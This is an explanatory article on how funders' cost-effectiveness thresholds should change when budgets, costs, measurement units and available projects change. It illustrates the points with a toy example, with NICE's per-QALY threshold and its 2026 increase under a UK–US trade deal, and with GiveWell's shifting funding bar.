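# Updating cost-effectiveness thresholds for AI safety funding when costs and budgets change quickly

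## What a cost-effectiveness threshold is and why its correct level moves

A cost-effectiveness threshold is the amount of good per dollar that a project must do before a funder will pay for it. Funders often call it "the bar". Health services in England and several other countries use thresholds to choose which treatments to cover, and some charitable foundations use them to choose grants. Some of these foundations fund AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes.

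Suppose such a funder set a threshold two years ago based on the available projects, their costs and its own budget. Since then, its budget has grown, salaries have risen, some projects have closed and new organisations have applied. Staff still compare every application with the old threshold. AI safety funding can change this much in two years, so the funder needs to know which changes make the old threshold wrong, and whether they make it too high or too low.

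### Opportunity cost and the six projects

The opportunity cost of funding a project is the good that the same money would have done in its best alternative use. A cost-effectiveness threshold expresses this as a single figure. A project is worth funding if it does more good than the same money would otherwise do.

Suppose a funder has $30m to spend in a year and six projects to choose from, each costing $10m. The funder measures the good each project does in a common unit, such as lives saved, years of healthy life, or small cuts in the probability of a catastrophe.

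| Project | Units per $1m | Cost per unit | Total units | Running cost from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | $83,000 | 120 | $10m |
| B | 10 | $100,000 | 100 | $20m |
| C | 8 | $125,000 | 80 | $30m |
| D | 6 | $167,000 | 60 | $40m |
| E | 4 | $250,000 | 40 | $50m |
| F | 2 | $500,000 | 20 | $60m |

The funder does best by starting at the top and paying for projects until the money runs out, which happens after C. That yields 300 units. Its marginal grant, the least cost-effective one it still makes, is C, so its threshold is 8 units per $1m. This is the budget-clearing threshold: the projects that pass cost exactly the money available. (Strictly, any figure above 6 and up to 8 would sort these six projects in the same way. The convention is to quote the marginal grant.)

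The same threshold can also be written as a maximum cost of $125,000 per unit. Health economists mostly quote a maximum cost per unit of benefit, but a minimum benefit per dollar is more natural for a foundation comparing grants. A "higher" threshold is easier to pass in the first form and harder in the second, so "looser" and "stricter" are less ambiguous.

The rule goes back to *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (1973), in which the economists Milton Weinstein and Richard Zeckhauser considered an agency that must choose among independent projects under a fixed budget. They showed that the best selection always depends on one number, λ, called the critical ratio. The agency fully funds every project whose ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, is above λ and rejects every project whose ratio is below it. If a project's ratio is exactly λ, the agency funds whatever fraction of it uses up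 the remaining budget.

In their example, the budget is 70 and five projects have ratios of 4.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.75. The first two projects cost 50 together. The remaining 20 pays for two-thirds of the third project, which costs 30, so λ is that project's ratio, 2.0.

Economists also call λ the shadow price of the budget, meaning the extra benefit that one more unit of money would bring. In the example, that unit would go to the partly funded project and bring 2.0 units of benefit. Weinstein and Zeckhauser also proved that an agency with no budget limit would choose the same projects if it counted each unit of money as worth λ units of benefit. The test for a single project then becomes b − λc > 0, which includes no terms for other projects. This makes thresholds convenient for a grantmaker, who can decide on one application without reopening all the others. It also makes an outdated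 threshold easy to miss, because the test reflects the other projects only through λ and looks the same when λ is wrong.

### When the budget moves

If the funder has $50m instead of $30m, the correct threshold falls to 4, because the budget now covers every grant down to E. If the funder keeps the threshold at 8, it still funds only A, B and C. It leaves $20m unspent and D and E, worth 100 units together, unfunded. A foundation that can save could partly defend this, because the $20m may do more good in a later year than D and E would do now. But it should then compare D and E with those later grants, and be able to say roughly how good it expects them to be.

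With only $20m, the correct threshold is 10. Under a threshold of 8, $30m worth of projects would pass, and the funder would have to choose among them on some basis other than cost-effectiveness. If it funds projects in order of arrival and B and C come first, it gets 180 units and has no money left for A, the best project on the list. Funding A and B would have produced 220 units.

Culyer (2015), in *Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds in Health Care*, used a bookshelf to explain both failures. Each book is a treatment. Its height is the health gained per dollar, its thickness is the total cost, and the books are arranged from tallest on the left to shortest on the right. A health service buys from the left until the money runs out. If its threshold is too loose for the budget, it ends up with an arbitrary set of treatments, in the extreme case the least productive of those that pass. If its threshold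 is too strict, patients go without treatments the service could have afforded, and part of the budget goes unspent. Culyer concluded that anyone who sets a budget also sets a threshold, and vice versa, whether or not they realize it.

A given change in the budget moves the threshold further when value per dollar falls more steeply from one project to the next. In the example it falls evenly, but there is no reason to expect that of a real list of projects.

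### When costs or units move

If the budget returns to $30m and every cost doubles, each project needs $20m for the same result, and the ratios become 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A funder that keeps its threshold at 8 now funds nothing, although A is still the best use of its money. The correct threshold is 5, since $30m covers A and half of B. Halving the old threshold to 4 would be too loose, because the budget buys only half as much as before and runs out before C.

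A change in the unit of measurement can produce the same list of figures. Some funders express cost-effectiveness as a multiple of a benchmark, such as cash given to a poor household. A project at 8 then does eight times as much good per dollar as the cash. If researchers find that the cash does twice as much good as previously believed, every multiple halves, and the list again runs 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. No project has become more expensive or less effective, so $30m still pays for A, B and C, and the correct threshold is 4.

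So the correct threshold can be 5 in one case and 4 in the other, even though the ratios are identical. To set it, a funder needs to know both its cost-effectiveness estimates and why they changed.

General inflation is a poor guide to how a threshold should change. *Cost-effectiveness thresholds* (Thokala, Ochalek and colleagues, 2018) responded to calls to raise health thresholds because they had stayed the same for years. It argued that a threshold which reflects what displaced services achieve depends on the efficiency of those services and has no relation to inflation. This seems a sound objection to automatic indexing, but "no relation" is too strong. The threshold is a sum of money per unit of benefit, so if the displaced services cost twice as much to provide, it doubles. The relevant prices are those of the inputs that the projects on the list use. For AI safety these are largely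 researchers' time and computing power, whose prices need not follow consumer prices.

### When the projects move

The correct threshold changes with the budget, input costs, the unit of measurement and the supply of projects. The last is the hardest to reason about, because good news about projects can either raise or lower the threshold.

*Determinants of Change in the Cost-effectiveness Threshold* (Paulden, O'Mahony and McCabe, 2017) examines which way each possible cause of change in a health service moves the threshold. In a service that is technically efficient, meaning it wastes none of its resources, a larger budget always loosens the threshold. More demand for treatments that are already well within the threshold always tightens it, because they use money that would have funded treatments further down the list. The same is true of the six projects: if A can now use $20m at its old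 ratio, a budget of $30m covers only A and B, and the threshold rises from 8 to 10.

For improvements in existing treatments, and for new ones, Paulden and his co-authors found no general direction. It depends on what caused the improvement, on whether the service already pays for the treatment, and on whether that treatment is the marginal one. New technologies differ according to whether they replace something on the list. A few variations on the example, all with $30m, make this less mysterious:

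- D improves from 6 to 9 units per $1m. It pushes out C, and the threshold becomes stricter, at 9.
- A finds a way to deliver its 120 units for $5m. The $5m it frees pays for half of D, and the threshold becomes looser, at 6.
- A does more good for the same $10m, rising from 12 to 15. The funder gets 30 more units, and the threshold stays at 8.
- A new organisation offers to do all of A's work at half the price. This has the same effect as A becoming cheaper. If the organisation did unrelated work at 9 units per $1m, it would push out C instead.

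A funder that learns its grantees have become more productive should therefore ask whether they now need less money or do more with the same amount, because higher productivity alone does not justify a stricter threshold.

Expected changes in the threshold matter as well as past ones. Paulden and colleagues pointed out that a moving threshold affects any decision made now whose costs and effects fall in later periods. Consider a three-year grant that produces 9 units per $1m, which passes today's threshold of 8. If the funder expects a smaller budget next year and a threshold of 10, the second and third instalments will take money from better projects. The grant may still be worth making, for instance because an organisation cannot hire on a one-year promise, but comparing all three instalments with today's threshold makes it look better than it is.

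### Lumpy, large and inherited grants

The six projects are tidier than real grants. Weinstein and Zeckhauser assumed that an agency can pay for any fraction of a project and get the same fraction of the benefit. Thokala and colleagues worked out what happens without that assumption, using an imaginary health service with £50m and seven possible treatments. They measured benefit in QALYs (one QALY is a year of life in full health). The two best treatments cost £42m together. If the service can divide treatments, the remaining £8m buys 36% of the next best, for a total of about 10,450 QALYs at a threshold of £5,500 per QALY. If it can only fund whole treatments, it can't add any of the three next best, because each costs more than £8m. Its best option is then to add the two worst treatments on the list, for a total of 10,000 QALYs at £49m.

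No threshold would select that package, because it includes treatments with worse cost-effectiveness ratios than some it leaves out. Paulden (2016), in *Opportunity cost and social values in health care resource allocation*, described the usual account of the threshold as a special case for this kind of reason. When treatments are indivisible, the correct threshold moves in steps as the size of the new treatment changes.

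Large projects need a stricter threshold than small ones, even when projects are divisible. In an example from Thokala and colleagues, a new treatment costs £5,200 per QALY, which is below the threshold of £5,500. At a total cost of £5.2m, it displaces part of the marginal treatment, and patients gain about 55 QALYs overall. Any spending on it beyond £8m would displace a treatment that costs only £5,000 per QALY, so that further spending would lose more QALYs than it gained. Lomas, Claxton and Martin (2018), in *Resolving the ‘cost-effective but unaffordable’ ‘paradox’*, argued that officials who call an expensive new drug cost-effective but unaffordable must be using a threshold that fails to reflect the scale and value of what the health service gives up. The same applies to a foundation considering one grant that would take a third of its annual budget.

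Past decisions also affect the correct threshold. Suppose the funder's $30m already goes to A, B and, for historical reasons, E. A new project that offers 5 units per $1m fails the threshold of 8, but if the funder would drop E to make room for it, the swap gains 10 units. Culyer called the threshold for an ideal list "first best" and the one based on what would actually be dropped "second best". He recommended the second-best figure, normally the looser of the two, for changes to an established programme. Replacing E with C would gain 40 units instead, but only if C is still available and the funder is willing to look for it. Which threshold to use therefore depends on how the funder actually behaves when it needs to free money.

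### What money can buy and what a benefit is worth

All of the thresholds so far come from a budget and a list of projects. Health economists call them supply-side thresholds. A demand-side threshold is based on how much a unit of benefit is worth to the people who pay for it. If the funder in the example values a unit at $200,000, it should accept anything above 5 units per $1m, whatever its budget. Projects A to D pass and together cost $40m, so a $30m budget cannot cover them all and a $50m budget leaves $10m unspent. According to Culyer, the two kinds of threshold are equal only when the whole system already gets as much health as it can.

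In practice, a threshold based on what a society is willing to pay can be very far from one based on what its health spending can achieve. The World Health Organization used to describe a treatment as relatively cost-effective if it saved a year of healthy life for less than three times a country's annual income per head. *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions* criticised this use of national income as a stand-in for what a society is willing to pay. For Tanzania the limit was $7,300, which Culyer compared with an estimate of $45 to $912 based on what health spending there could achieve. A ministry that applied the WHO's limit would have used up its budget while far better treatments went unfunded. Thokala and colleagues report that the WHO has since backed away from the rule.

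*Rethinking cost-effectiveness in the era of zero healthcare spending growth* includes an example of the same mistake. A clinic has $1m and 1,000 patients, and its current treatment costs $1,000 per patient and adds half a QALY. A new treatment costs $2,000 per patient and adds 0.6. Each QALY gained by switching a patient to the new treatment costs $10,000, well within commonly accepted limits. But if the clinic switches, its budget covers only 500 patients, and the total falls from 500 QALYs to 300.

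Demand-side figures help settle how large the budget should be. People's stated willingness to pay for a QALY usually exceeds what health services spend per QALY at the margin, which Thokala and colleagues take as suggestive evidence for bigger health budgets. Demand-side figures are therefore useful to a donor who has not yet decided how much to give away, while the supply-side figure is the relevant one for a programme officer with a fixed allocation. Some of the best-known thresholds have no firm basis in either kind of figure. Thokala and colleagues trace the one used by NICE, the body that appraises treatments for the English health service, broadly to precedent and judgement.

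## NICE's threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, 1999 to 2026

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England must pay for. For more than twenty years it judged them against the same threshold, £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, while prices, the health budget and the available treatments changed. In April 2026 ministers raised the threshold as part of a trade deal with the United States.

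NICE compares a new medicine with current care. Suppose current care costs £4,000 per patient and gives 5 QALYs, while a new drug costs £16,000 and gives 5.5. The drug costs £12,000 more and adds half a QALY, so its incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is £24,000 per QALY. Under the principles quoted in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, NICE generally considered anything below £20,000 per QALY cost-effective. Between £20,000 and £30,000, its committees needed reasons other than cost-effectiveness to accept a treatment, so they might have accepted or rejected this drug. If NICE recommends the drug, the NHS is legally required to fund it, normally within three months, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025).

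NICE could also exceed its standard range. For ultra-rare diseases it uses £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, and for some treatments that can cure, its methods allow prices about 10% higher on average. NICE cited this flexibility when explaining why the standard threshold had never changed. Over 40% of submissions to NICE have ratios above £30,000, according to *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*. The published threshold was therefore more stable than the amount NICE was willing to pay.

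### What the range was worth

NICE had no explicit threshold when it opened in 1999. *NICE and Fair?*, a history of NICE's methods, describes how its committees relied on their own judgement in the early years. NICE formally adopted the range in 2004. The Department of Health and Social Care says the range reflected patterns in the committees' past decisions and calls it a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access.

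UK consumer prices rose by roughly 80% between 2004 and early 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics. NICE's range would have had to rise to about £36,000 to £54,000 to keep its 2004 purchasing power. Instead, inflation reduced its value to about £11,000 to £17,000 in 2004 money, a large tightening that nobody decided on.

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, wanted the threshold raised to £40,000 to £50,000 and then linked to inflation, according to the European Medical Journal's *ABPI calls for NICE cost-effectiveness threshold review*. ABPI's *We're not doing everything we can* adjusts £30,000 in two ways, by general inflation since 1999 and by the growth of NHS England's budget since 2014. The inflation adjustment starts from 1999, when NICE had no explicit threshold. Neither index measures how much health the NHS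 gives up when it pays for a new drug.

According to *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026), adjusting the threshold for inflation assumes that the NHS still cuts the same mix of services to make room for a new drug, and that the patients who lose those services have the same needs as before. It also assumes that the original figure was right, although NICE had never derived it from evidence on displaced care.

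The budget grew faster than prices. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* puts the Department's day-to-day budget at £202bn for 2025/26, roughly three times what the NHS in England spent in 2004. That growth alone would have raised the correct threshold, but an ageing population and new treatments can absorb the extra money and lower it again. So neither the price index nor the budget shows whether NICE's range had become too strict.

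### Searching for the right level

Anthony Culyer and colleagues argued in *Searching for a threshold, not setting one* (2007) that NICE should find the threshold rather than choose it, because Parliament in effect fixes it when setting the health budget. If the NHS provides one treatment at £40,000 per QALY and leaves another at £15,000 unfunded, moving money from the first to the second would produce more health. The threshold is the cost per QALY at which no such swaps remain. On this view, NICE's figure is an estimate that it should revise as evidence comes in.

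The health economists Stephen Birch and Amiram Gafni made the more basic objection that applying a fixed threshold to each treatment separately doesn't limit total spending, which can keep growing even if every treatment passes. NICE recommends about 70 medicines a year. If each added £20m to the annual drugs bill, the bill would rise by £1.4bn every year, and a committee that looked only at cost per QALY would miss the increase. Birch and Gafni wanted decision-makers to name the existing programme that would lose funding and show that the new treatment does more good. That would make the opportunity cost visible, but NICE would need to know what local managers are going to cut, and it mostly doesn't.

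A good estimate of the threshold would meet part of this objection, because it would build the average loss from such cuts into every decision. Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, led the best-known attempt. Claxton and colleagues (2015), in a report on how to estimate NICE's threshold, used the fact that local health authorities in England had different amounts to spend:

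1. They estimated how an area's spending on cancer, circulatory disease and other groups of illness changed with its total budget.
2. They estimated how deaths from those illnesses changed with the spending. Areas with sicker populations tend to have both higher spending and more deaths, so they had to separate the effect of money from the effect of need.
3. They converted the deaths into years of life and then into QALYs.

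Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY for spending in about 2008. They estimated an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000 and a 97% probability that it was below £30,000. If they are right, the drug in the example does harm overall, because its extra £12,000 per patient would have produced about 0.9 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS and the drug adds only 0.5.

The third step is the weakest because the data recorded deaths, so the team had to assume that money reduces illness in about the same proportion as it reduces years of life lost. This assumption matters a great deal for mental health or joint pain, where few patients die. The result also depends on the method used. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists an earlier estimate of £18,317 by the same team for the same year, and notes that a core group of authors produced all the main estimates.

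Claxton's £13,000 is in 2008 prices, but critics of NICE often compare it directly with the current range. Adjusted for consumer prices, it comes to roughly £21,000 in 2026, just inside the old range, though Vallejo-Torres and colleagues would object to that adjustment too, for the reasons above. Later estimates are lower. For 2003/4 to 2012/13, Lomas and colleagues put the cost at £5,000 to £15,000 per QALY, and Martin and colleagues put it at £5,000 to £10,000. Even the top of Martin and colleagues' range stays below £20,000 after inflation. The evidence therefore suggests that the old range was too high, at least towards its upper end, despite two decades of inflation, but how much too high is far less certain.

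### The trade deal

NICE did not plan to reconsider the threshold until 2028, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Is the government’s pricing dispute with industry affecting medicines access for patients?* Drug companies wanted it to act sooner. In August 2025, they and the government failed to agree on the rebates companies pay on sales of branded medicines to the NHS, and some companies threatened to withdraw investment from the UK, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. At the same time, the US government was pressing for higher drug prices and threatening tariffs.

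On 1 December 2025 the UK government announced a deal under which the United States would charge no tariffs on British medicines for at least three years. In return, the UK would cap the rebates, increase its spending on innovative medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP over ten years, and raise NICE's threshold to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY.

Only NICE's board, not ministers, could change the threshold, and its legal duties limited it to considering effects on health and care. The government therefore gave the health secretary a power to direct NICE. The Department of Health and Social Care argued that an elected minister should answer for the threshold because it affects industry and the wider economy as well as patients. Samantha Roberts, then NICE's chief executive, agreed in a statement on the day of the announcement that government should decide the level of health spending (NICE, 2025).

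That is a good argument for letting ministers set the budget, but not the threshold. On Culyer's view, a minister who sets both separately will usually get one of them wrong. The government set a spending target for medicines, which are one part of the budget, and raised the threshold to help reach it. BMJ Group's *The UK government must publish a detailed impact assessment* warned that further price rises may follow, because the new threshold may not generate enough spending to meet the target. The change also applies only to NICE's technology appraisals, which mainly cover medicines. If the NHS judges other care more strictly, it will pay more for a QALY from a new drug than for one from a clinic.

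NICE expected the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year. It was already recommending 91% of the medicines it evaluated, so there were few rejections to reverse. The effect on prices could be larger. A drug that adds half a QALY can cost up to £15,000 more than current care at a limit of £30,000 per QALY, and up to £17,500 more at £35,000. A company that would have sold at the lower price can now ask for the higher one.

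### Appraisals already under way

NICE was in the middle of many appraisals during the four months between the announcement and the new threshold. It normally applies a change in methods only to appraisals that begin afterwards. NICE (2026) explained in January that this would not work here, because companies expecting a rejection or a lower price under the old threshold would delay or withdraw their applications and come back in April, and patients would wait longer for new medicines.

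NICE's committees therefore kept meeting and applying the old range. If a medicine passed, NICE published its guidance as usual. If it failed, and the company indicated that the new range could change the result, NICE paused the case. Once the new threshold was in force, NICE would add £5,000 to the maximum cost per QALY that the committee had already chosen for that medicine, without further discussion. For example, if a committee had set a limit of £22,000 and the drug cost £26,000 per QALY, the limit would rise to £27,000 and the drug would pass. A drug that cost £29,000 per QALY would still fail, and NICE would reject it without waiting for April.

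This kept the committees from reopening every case and gave companies little reason to hold back. It also applied the same £5,000 adjustment to every medicine, regardless of why a committee had set its original limit. NICE did not reopen earlier rejections, though a company could ask for a new appraisal if it had, for instance, significant new evidence. If ministers had not issued the direction in time, NICE would have decided the paused cases under the old range.

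### Who pays for the looser threshold

The government sees the deal as protecting an industry that, according to its *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes*, added £28.5bn to the economy in 2025 and employs over 50,000 people. It also expects companies to launch new treatments in Britain sooner. ABPI's *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* argues that medicines are treated unfairly, because many standard NHS services would fail the tests that medicines face. Those services may well fail, and that would be a reason for a looser threshold if they were what new drugs displaced. But Claxton tried to estimate what the NHS actually gives up when money is short, counting good and bad services together, and found that this care costs less per QALY than the new drugs.

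Estimates of the cost differ. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, gave a figure of around £1bn, while the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, reported a planned increase of £3.3bn in spending on branded medicines between 2025/26 and 2028/29. Claxton told The Pharmaceutical Journal that raising the upper limit to £35,000 would eventually cost about £5bn a year. The Department said the money would come from the budget increase it received earlier in 2025, and Streeting promised not to cut services. Ed Wilson, a health economist at the University of Exeter, replied that money the NHS has yet to allocate has the same opportunity cost, because the NHS could spend it on waiting lists instead.

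Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra £1bn a year spent on new medicines in England leads to about 4,500 more deaths and a loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs. This implies that displaced care costs about £8,300 per QALY, in line with the later studies. At £21,000 per QALY, which is Claxton's figure adjusted for inflation, the loss would be about 48,000 QALYs. If the £1bn all went on treatments at £30,000 per QALY, the patients who get them would gain about 33,000 QALYs. The net loss would then be about 87,000 QALYs if displaced care costs £8,300 per QALY, and 14,000 if it costs £21,000. If the money went on higher prices for drugs that the NHS would have bought anyway, patients would gain no QALYs to offset the loss.

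In July 2026, Cross, Claxton and Hill estimated in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* that the deal would cost the English NHS £44.7bn by the end of 2036 and cause about 229,000 excess deaths. These figures cover the whole deal, including the spending target, and assume that the government keeps its promise to the drug companies without giving the NHS additional money to pay for it. A later government could act differently, so the size of the harm is less certain than its direction.

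Cross and colleagues also doubt that the benefits will appear. The UK is a small part of the world market for medicines, and they find limited evidence that its prices affect where companies invest. A US Supreme Court ruling has since cut the tariffs that the UK was trying to avoid from a proposed 100% to 10%. The government has assessed the threshold change itself, but a health minister ruled out publishing the assessment in a written answer to Parliament, because it contains commercially sensitive information (Ahmed, 2026, *Drugs*).

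### Since April 2026

By early July, NICE had approved nine additional medicines since the change, including treatments for brain tumours and advanced stomach cancer, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* (2026). The announcement also repeats NICE's forecast of up to five extra medicines a year. Nine in about three months is well above that rate, probably in large part because the results of the paused appraisals arrived together. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports the ABPI's early estimate of how many patients stand to gain. Patients who lose out are much harder to count, because no one tells them that spending on drugs has lengthened their wait for a scan or an operation.

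NICE also changed how it measures QALYs that year. It derives them partly from a questionnaire about patients' health, and by August 2026 it had adopted a version with five possible answers per question instead of three, along with new valuations by the public of the resulting health states. Cross and colleagues expected this to credit new medicines with more QALYs for the same benefit, making the threshold even easier to meet. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the ABPI, Lamb (2026) feared that some medicines would be credited with fewer QALYs, particularly those that improve quality of life without extending survival. Both may be right about different drugs. Either way, £25,000 per QALY in late 2026 is not quite equivalent to £25,000 per QALY in April.

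Drug companies benefited from the old range mainly because they knew it in advance. They could estimate years ahead what the NHS would pay for a drug still in trials. The Department's impact assessment says the fixed threshold gave companies a stable environment for their decisions. It also says that a ministerial power to change the threshold could make the UK less predictable, but it assumes ministers will use the power very rarely.

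But NICE had no regular procedure for updating the threshold when new evidence appeared. Claxton's estimate supported a lower threshold, but the range stayed the same for another eleven years. It then rose by £5,000 after negotiations over tariffs and investment, and the government has published no calculation for that figure. The new range is worth about £14,000 to £19,000 in 2004 money, so the increase did not make up for inflation. In *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, welcomes the end of the freeze but asks for a predictable process in which ministers review evidence before any further change. For now, the timetable comes from the trade deal. The tariff promise lasts three years, and the UK has agreed to set up a working group with the industry to make further changes by January 2029.

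## The thresholds of GiveWell and Coefficient Giving in global health, 2021 to 2026

NICE changed its threshold once in more than twenty years, but two American funders of global health programmes have each changed theirs several times since 2021, and they publish their reasons. GiveWell researches charities and directs donations to the most cost-effective programmes it can find, such as bednets against malaria. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. It started as a project within GiveWell and has historically been GiveWell's largest donor. It also funds AI safety, under a separate threshold.

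### GiveWell's forecasts and its threshold

GiveWell states cost-effectiveness as a multiple of a benchmark, originally cash given to poor households, so 8x means eight times as cost-effective as the benchmark. GiveWell told its board that, as a rough guide, saving a life for about $5,000 corresponds to 8x–16x, and saving one for $10,000 corresponds to 4x–8x.

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says that GiveWell sets its threshold at a level where it expects to fully fund every opportunity it finds above that level. This budget-clearing threshold depends on forecasts of how much money will be available and what grants researchers will find.

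| Date | Threshold | Funding at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 2021 | 8x | |
| Late 2021 | 8x, with some grants at 5x to 8x | At least $500m expected in 2021, with an aim of $1bn a year by 2025 |
| Early 2022 | About 6x | Forecast of $766m |
| July 2022 | 10x | Forecast of $500m to $600m |
| April 2023 | 10x | $400m to $800m expected in 2025 |
| November 2025 | 8x | $616m raised in the year to January 2026 |
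| May 2026 | 6x | About $1bn of grants expected in 2026 |

In late 2021 GiveWell expected to find $400m of grants at 8x or better and to have at least $160m left over, according to a passage quoted by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. It planned to spend about $50m of the surplus on grants at 5x to 8x. Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (2021) reported that it would keep the other $110m for later. GiveWell's *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021) set out its goal for future spending, and GiveWell later told its board that it had expected a threshold of 6x at that level of spending.

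GiveDirectly objected that holding money back would discourage other donors by implying that their donations could do little good. GiveDirectly had an interest in the matter, since it could have spent the money at once, but the worry was reasonable because a published forecast can change the budget it is meant to predict. Berger and Favaloro (2022) described a similar effect in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought that some donors had held off after hearing about its large planned contribution and GiveWell's surplus, and he felt partly responsible for the funding gap that followed.

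By July 2022 the surplus had become a shortage. GiveWell (2022) expected funding of $500m to $600m, down from the $766m it had forecast in February. Markets had fallen, and Open Philanthropy had reduced its planned contribution for the year from $500m to $350m. At the same time, GiveWell's researchers expected to find up to $750m of grants at 6x or better, compared with about $500m the year before. Less money and more good projects were both reasons to raise the threshold, and GiveWell raised it to 10x.

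Miranda Kaplan, a GiveWell staff member, explained the decision to a reader who found the figure arbitrary. GiveWell makes grants throughout the year, so if it kept funding everything at 6x, it could run out of money before it had funded all the grants at 10x or better. The funder in the first example makes this mistake by paying for B and C because they arrive before A. Kaplan agreed that the exact level had been somewhat arbitrary. She thought the threshold should be stricter and firmer because donations are hard to predict, with money carried over between years to offset unexpected changes.

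When GiveWell raised its threshold to 10x, it expected to pause investigations of programmes that were clearly below that level, so some research stopped before it could lead to a grant. But any money that GiveWell had not spent at 5x to 8x in 2021 could now go to grants at 10x. Holding money back therefore looks right in hindsight, though partly by luck, since GiveWell had not foreseen the fall in markets. It also carried over much less than the planned $110m, because it had miscalculated its income and spending.

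### Keeping the threshold steady

GiveWell (2023) kept its threshold at 10x and said it would hold back money in good fundraising years to avoid changing the threshold by large amounts. Moving $10m from an 8x grant this year to a 10x grant next year does 25% more good, ignoring investment returns. GiveWell also didn't want charities to plan an expansion and then find that the threshold had changed before they could apply.

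GiveWell also admitted that its 2021 forecast had been a single figure that did not properly account for uncertainty. Its new forecast gave a 50% chance of raising between $400m and $800m in 2025. It raised $616m, near the middle of that range, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. The old forecast of about $1bn had assumed $500m from Open Philanthropy and roughly $450m from everyone else. Open Philanthropy provided $100m and other donors $516m, so Open Philanthropy's change of plan accounts for the whole shortfall. GiveWell's threshold depended more on the finances and priorities of a single foundation than on the general state of philanthropy.

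GiveWell now relies less on fundraising forecasts. It began 2025 with $413m available, nearly enough for all the grants it approved that year, and plans to begin every year with enough to cover that year's grants. It can then hold most of the money it raises in one year until the next, when it knows how much it has. The delay is a drawback if needs are more urgent now, but it removes much of the uncertainty about the budget when GiveWell sets its threshold.

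GiveWell's threshold was 8x in November 2025 (GiveWell, 2025). In December, GiveWell had no plans for further changes, but by May 2026 it had lowered the threshold to 6x, which it attributed to higher funding projections. It expected to make about $1bn of grants in 2026, the amount it had associated with a 6x threshold five years earlier.

The match is partly a coincidence, because the list of projects has changed too. Cuts in foreign aid in 2025 left good programmes without money, and GiveWell's research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years. At a given budget, both changes should have made the threshold stricter. The team's growth matters because GiveWell's rule covers only the opportunities GiveWell finds. A funder with few researchers may spend its whole budget at a loose threshold while there are better projects that no one has investigated.

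GiveWell estimates that lowering its threshold from 8x to 6x may add about $90m in grants in 2026, or roughly a tenth of its grantmaking. Most of its grants are well above the threshold.

### GiveDirectly and the benchmark

Until November 2025 the benchmark was GiveDirectly's main programme, which gives households in poor villages about $1,000 with no conditions. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* announced in November 2024 that this programme was three to four times as cost-effective as GiveWell had thought. GiveDirectly had not changed how it gave out money. GiveWell had reviewed the evidence formally for the first time since 2019 and changed several of its estimates:

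- People who receive cash spend it locally, which helps their neighbours. A study in Kenya found $2,500 of local economic activity for every $1,000 transferred. GiveWell had previously assumed that neighbours end up slightly worse off. Even after large discounts for uncertainty, this change alone accounted for almost half of the increase.
- The gains to recipients fade more slowly than GiveWell had assumed.
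- Recipients in Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda are poorer than those in Kenya, on whom the old model was based, so each dollar does more good.
- Fewer young children die in households that receive cash, though this adds little to the total because the programme is expensive and many households have no young children.

If GiveWell had updated its benchmark, every program's cost-effectiveness as a multiple of that benchmark would have fallen to between a quarter and a third of its old value, because the benchmark would have risen from about 0.003 units of value per dollar to between 0.009 and 0.012. GiveWell defines one unit of value as the benefit of doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year.

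| Units of value per dollar | Multiple of 0.003 | If the benchmark had tripled | If the benchmark had quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 10x | 3.3x | 2.5x |
| 0.024 | 8x | 2.7x | 2x |
| 0.018 | 6x | 2x | 1.5x |

A funder that kept a threshold of 10x after such an update would have required 0.09 to 0.12 units per dollar and rejected almost everything it used to fund. As with the six projects, it should have divided the threshold by the same factor of three to four. GiveWell instead kept using the old benchmark value and said that the re-estimate would not change its grantmaking. *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) put the cash programme at 30% to 40% as cost-effective as GiveWell's marginal grant, as expected for a programme at three to four times the old benchmark when the threshold is 10x.

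In November 2025, GiveWell made the separation permanent, so new evidence about GiveDirectly no longer affects the benchmark. GiveWell now calculates the benchmark from the cost of doubling consumption for someone who lives on $2.15 a day, in 2017 dollars adjusted for local prices (GiveWell 2026). This again comes to about 0.003 units of value per dollar, or roughly $330 per unit, and GiveWell chose the method partly because it preserves the old scale. The threshold changed in the same month, but because the scale stayed the same, the moves to 8x and then 6x did lower the bar for funding. The most GiveWell will pay for a unit of value has risen from about $33 at 10x to $42 at 8x and $56 at 6x.

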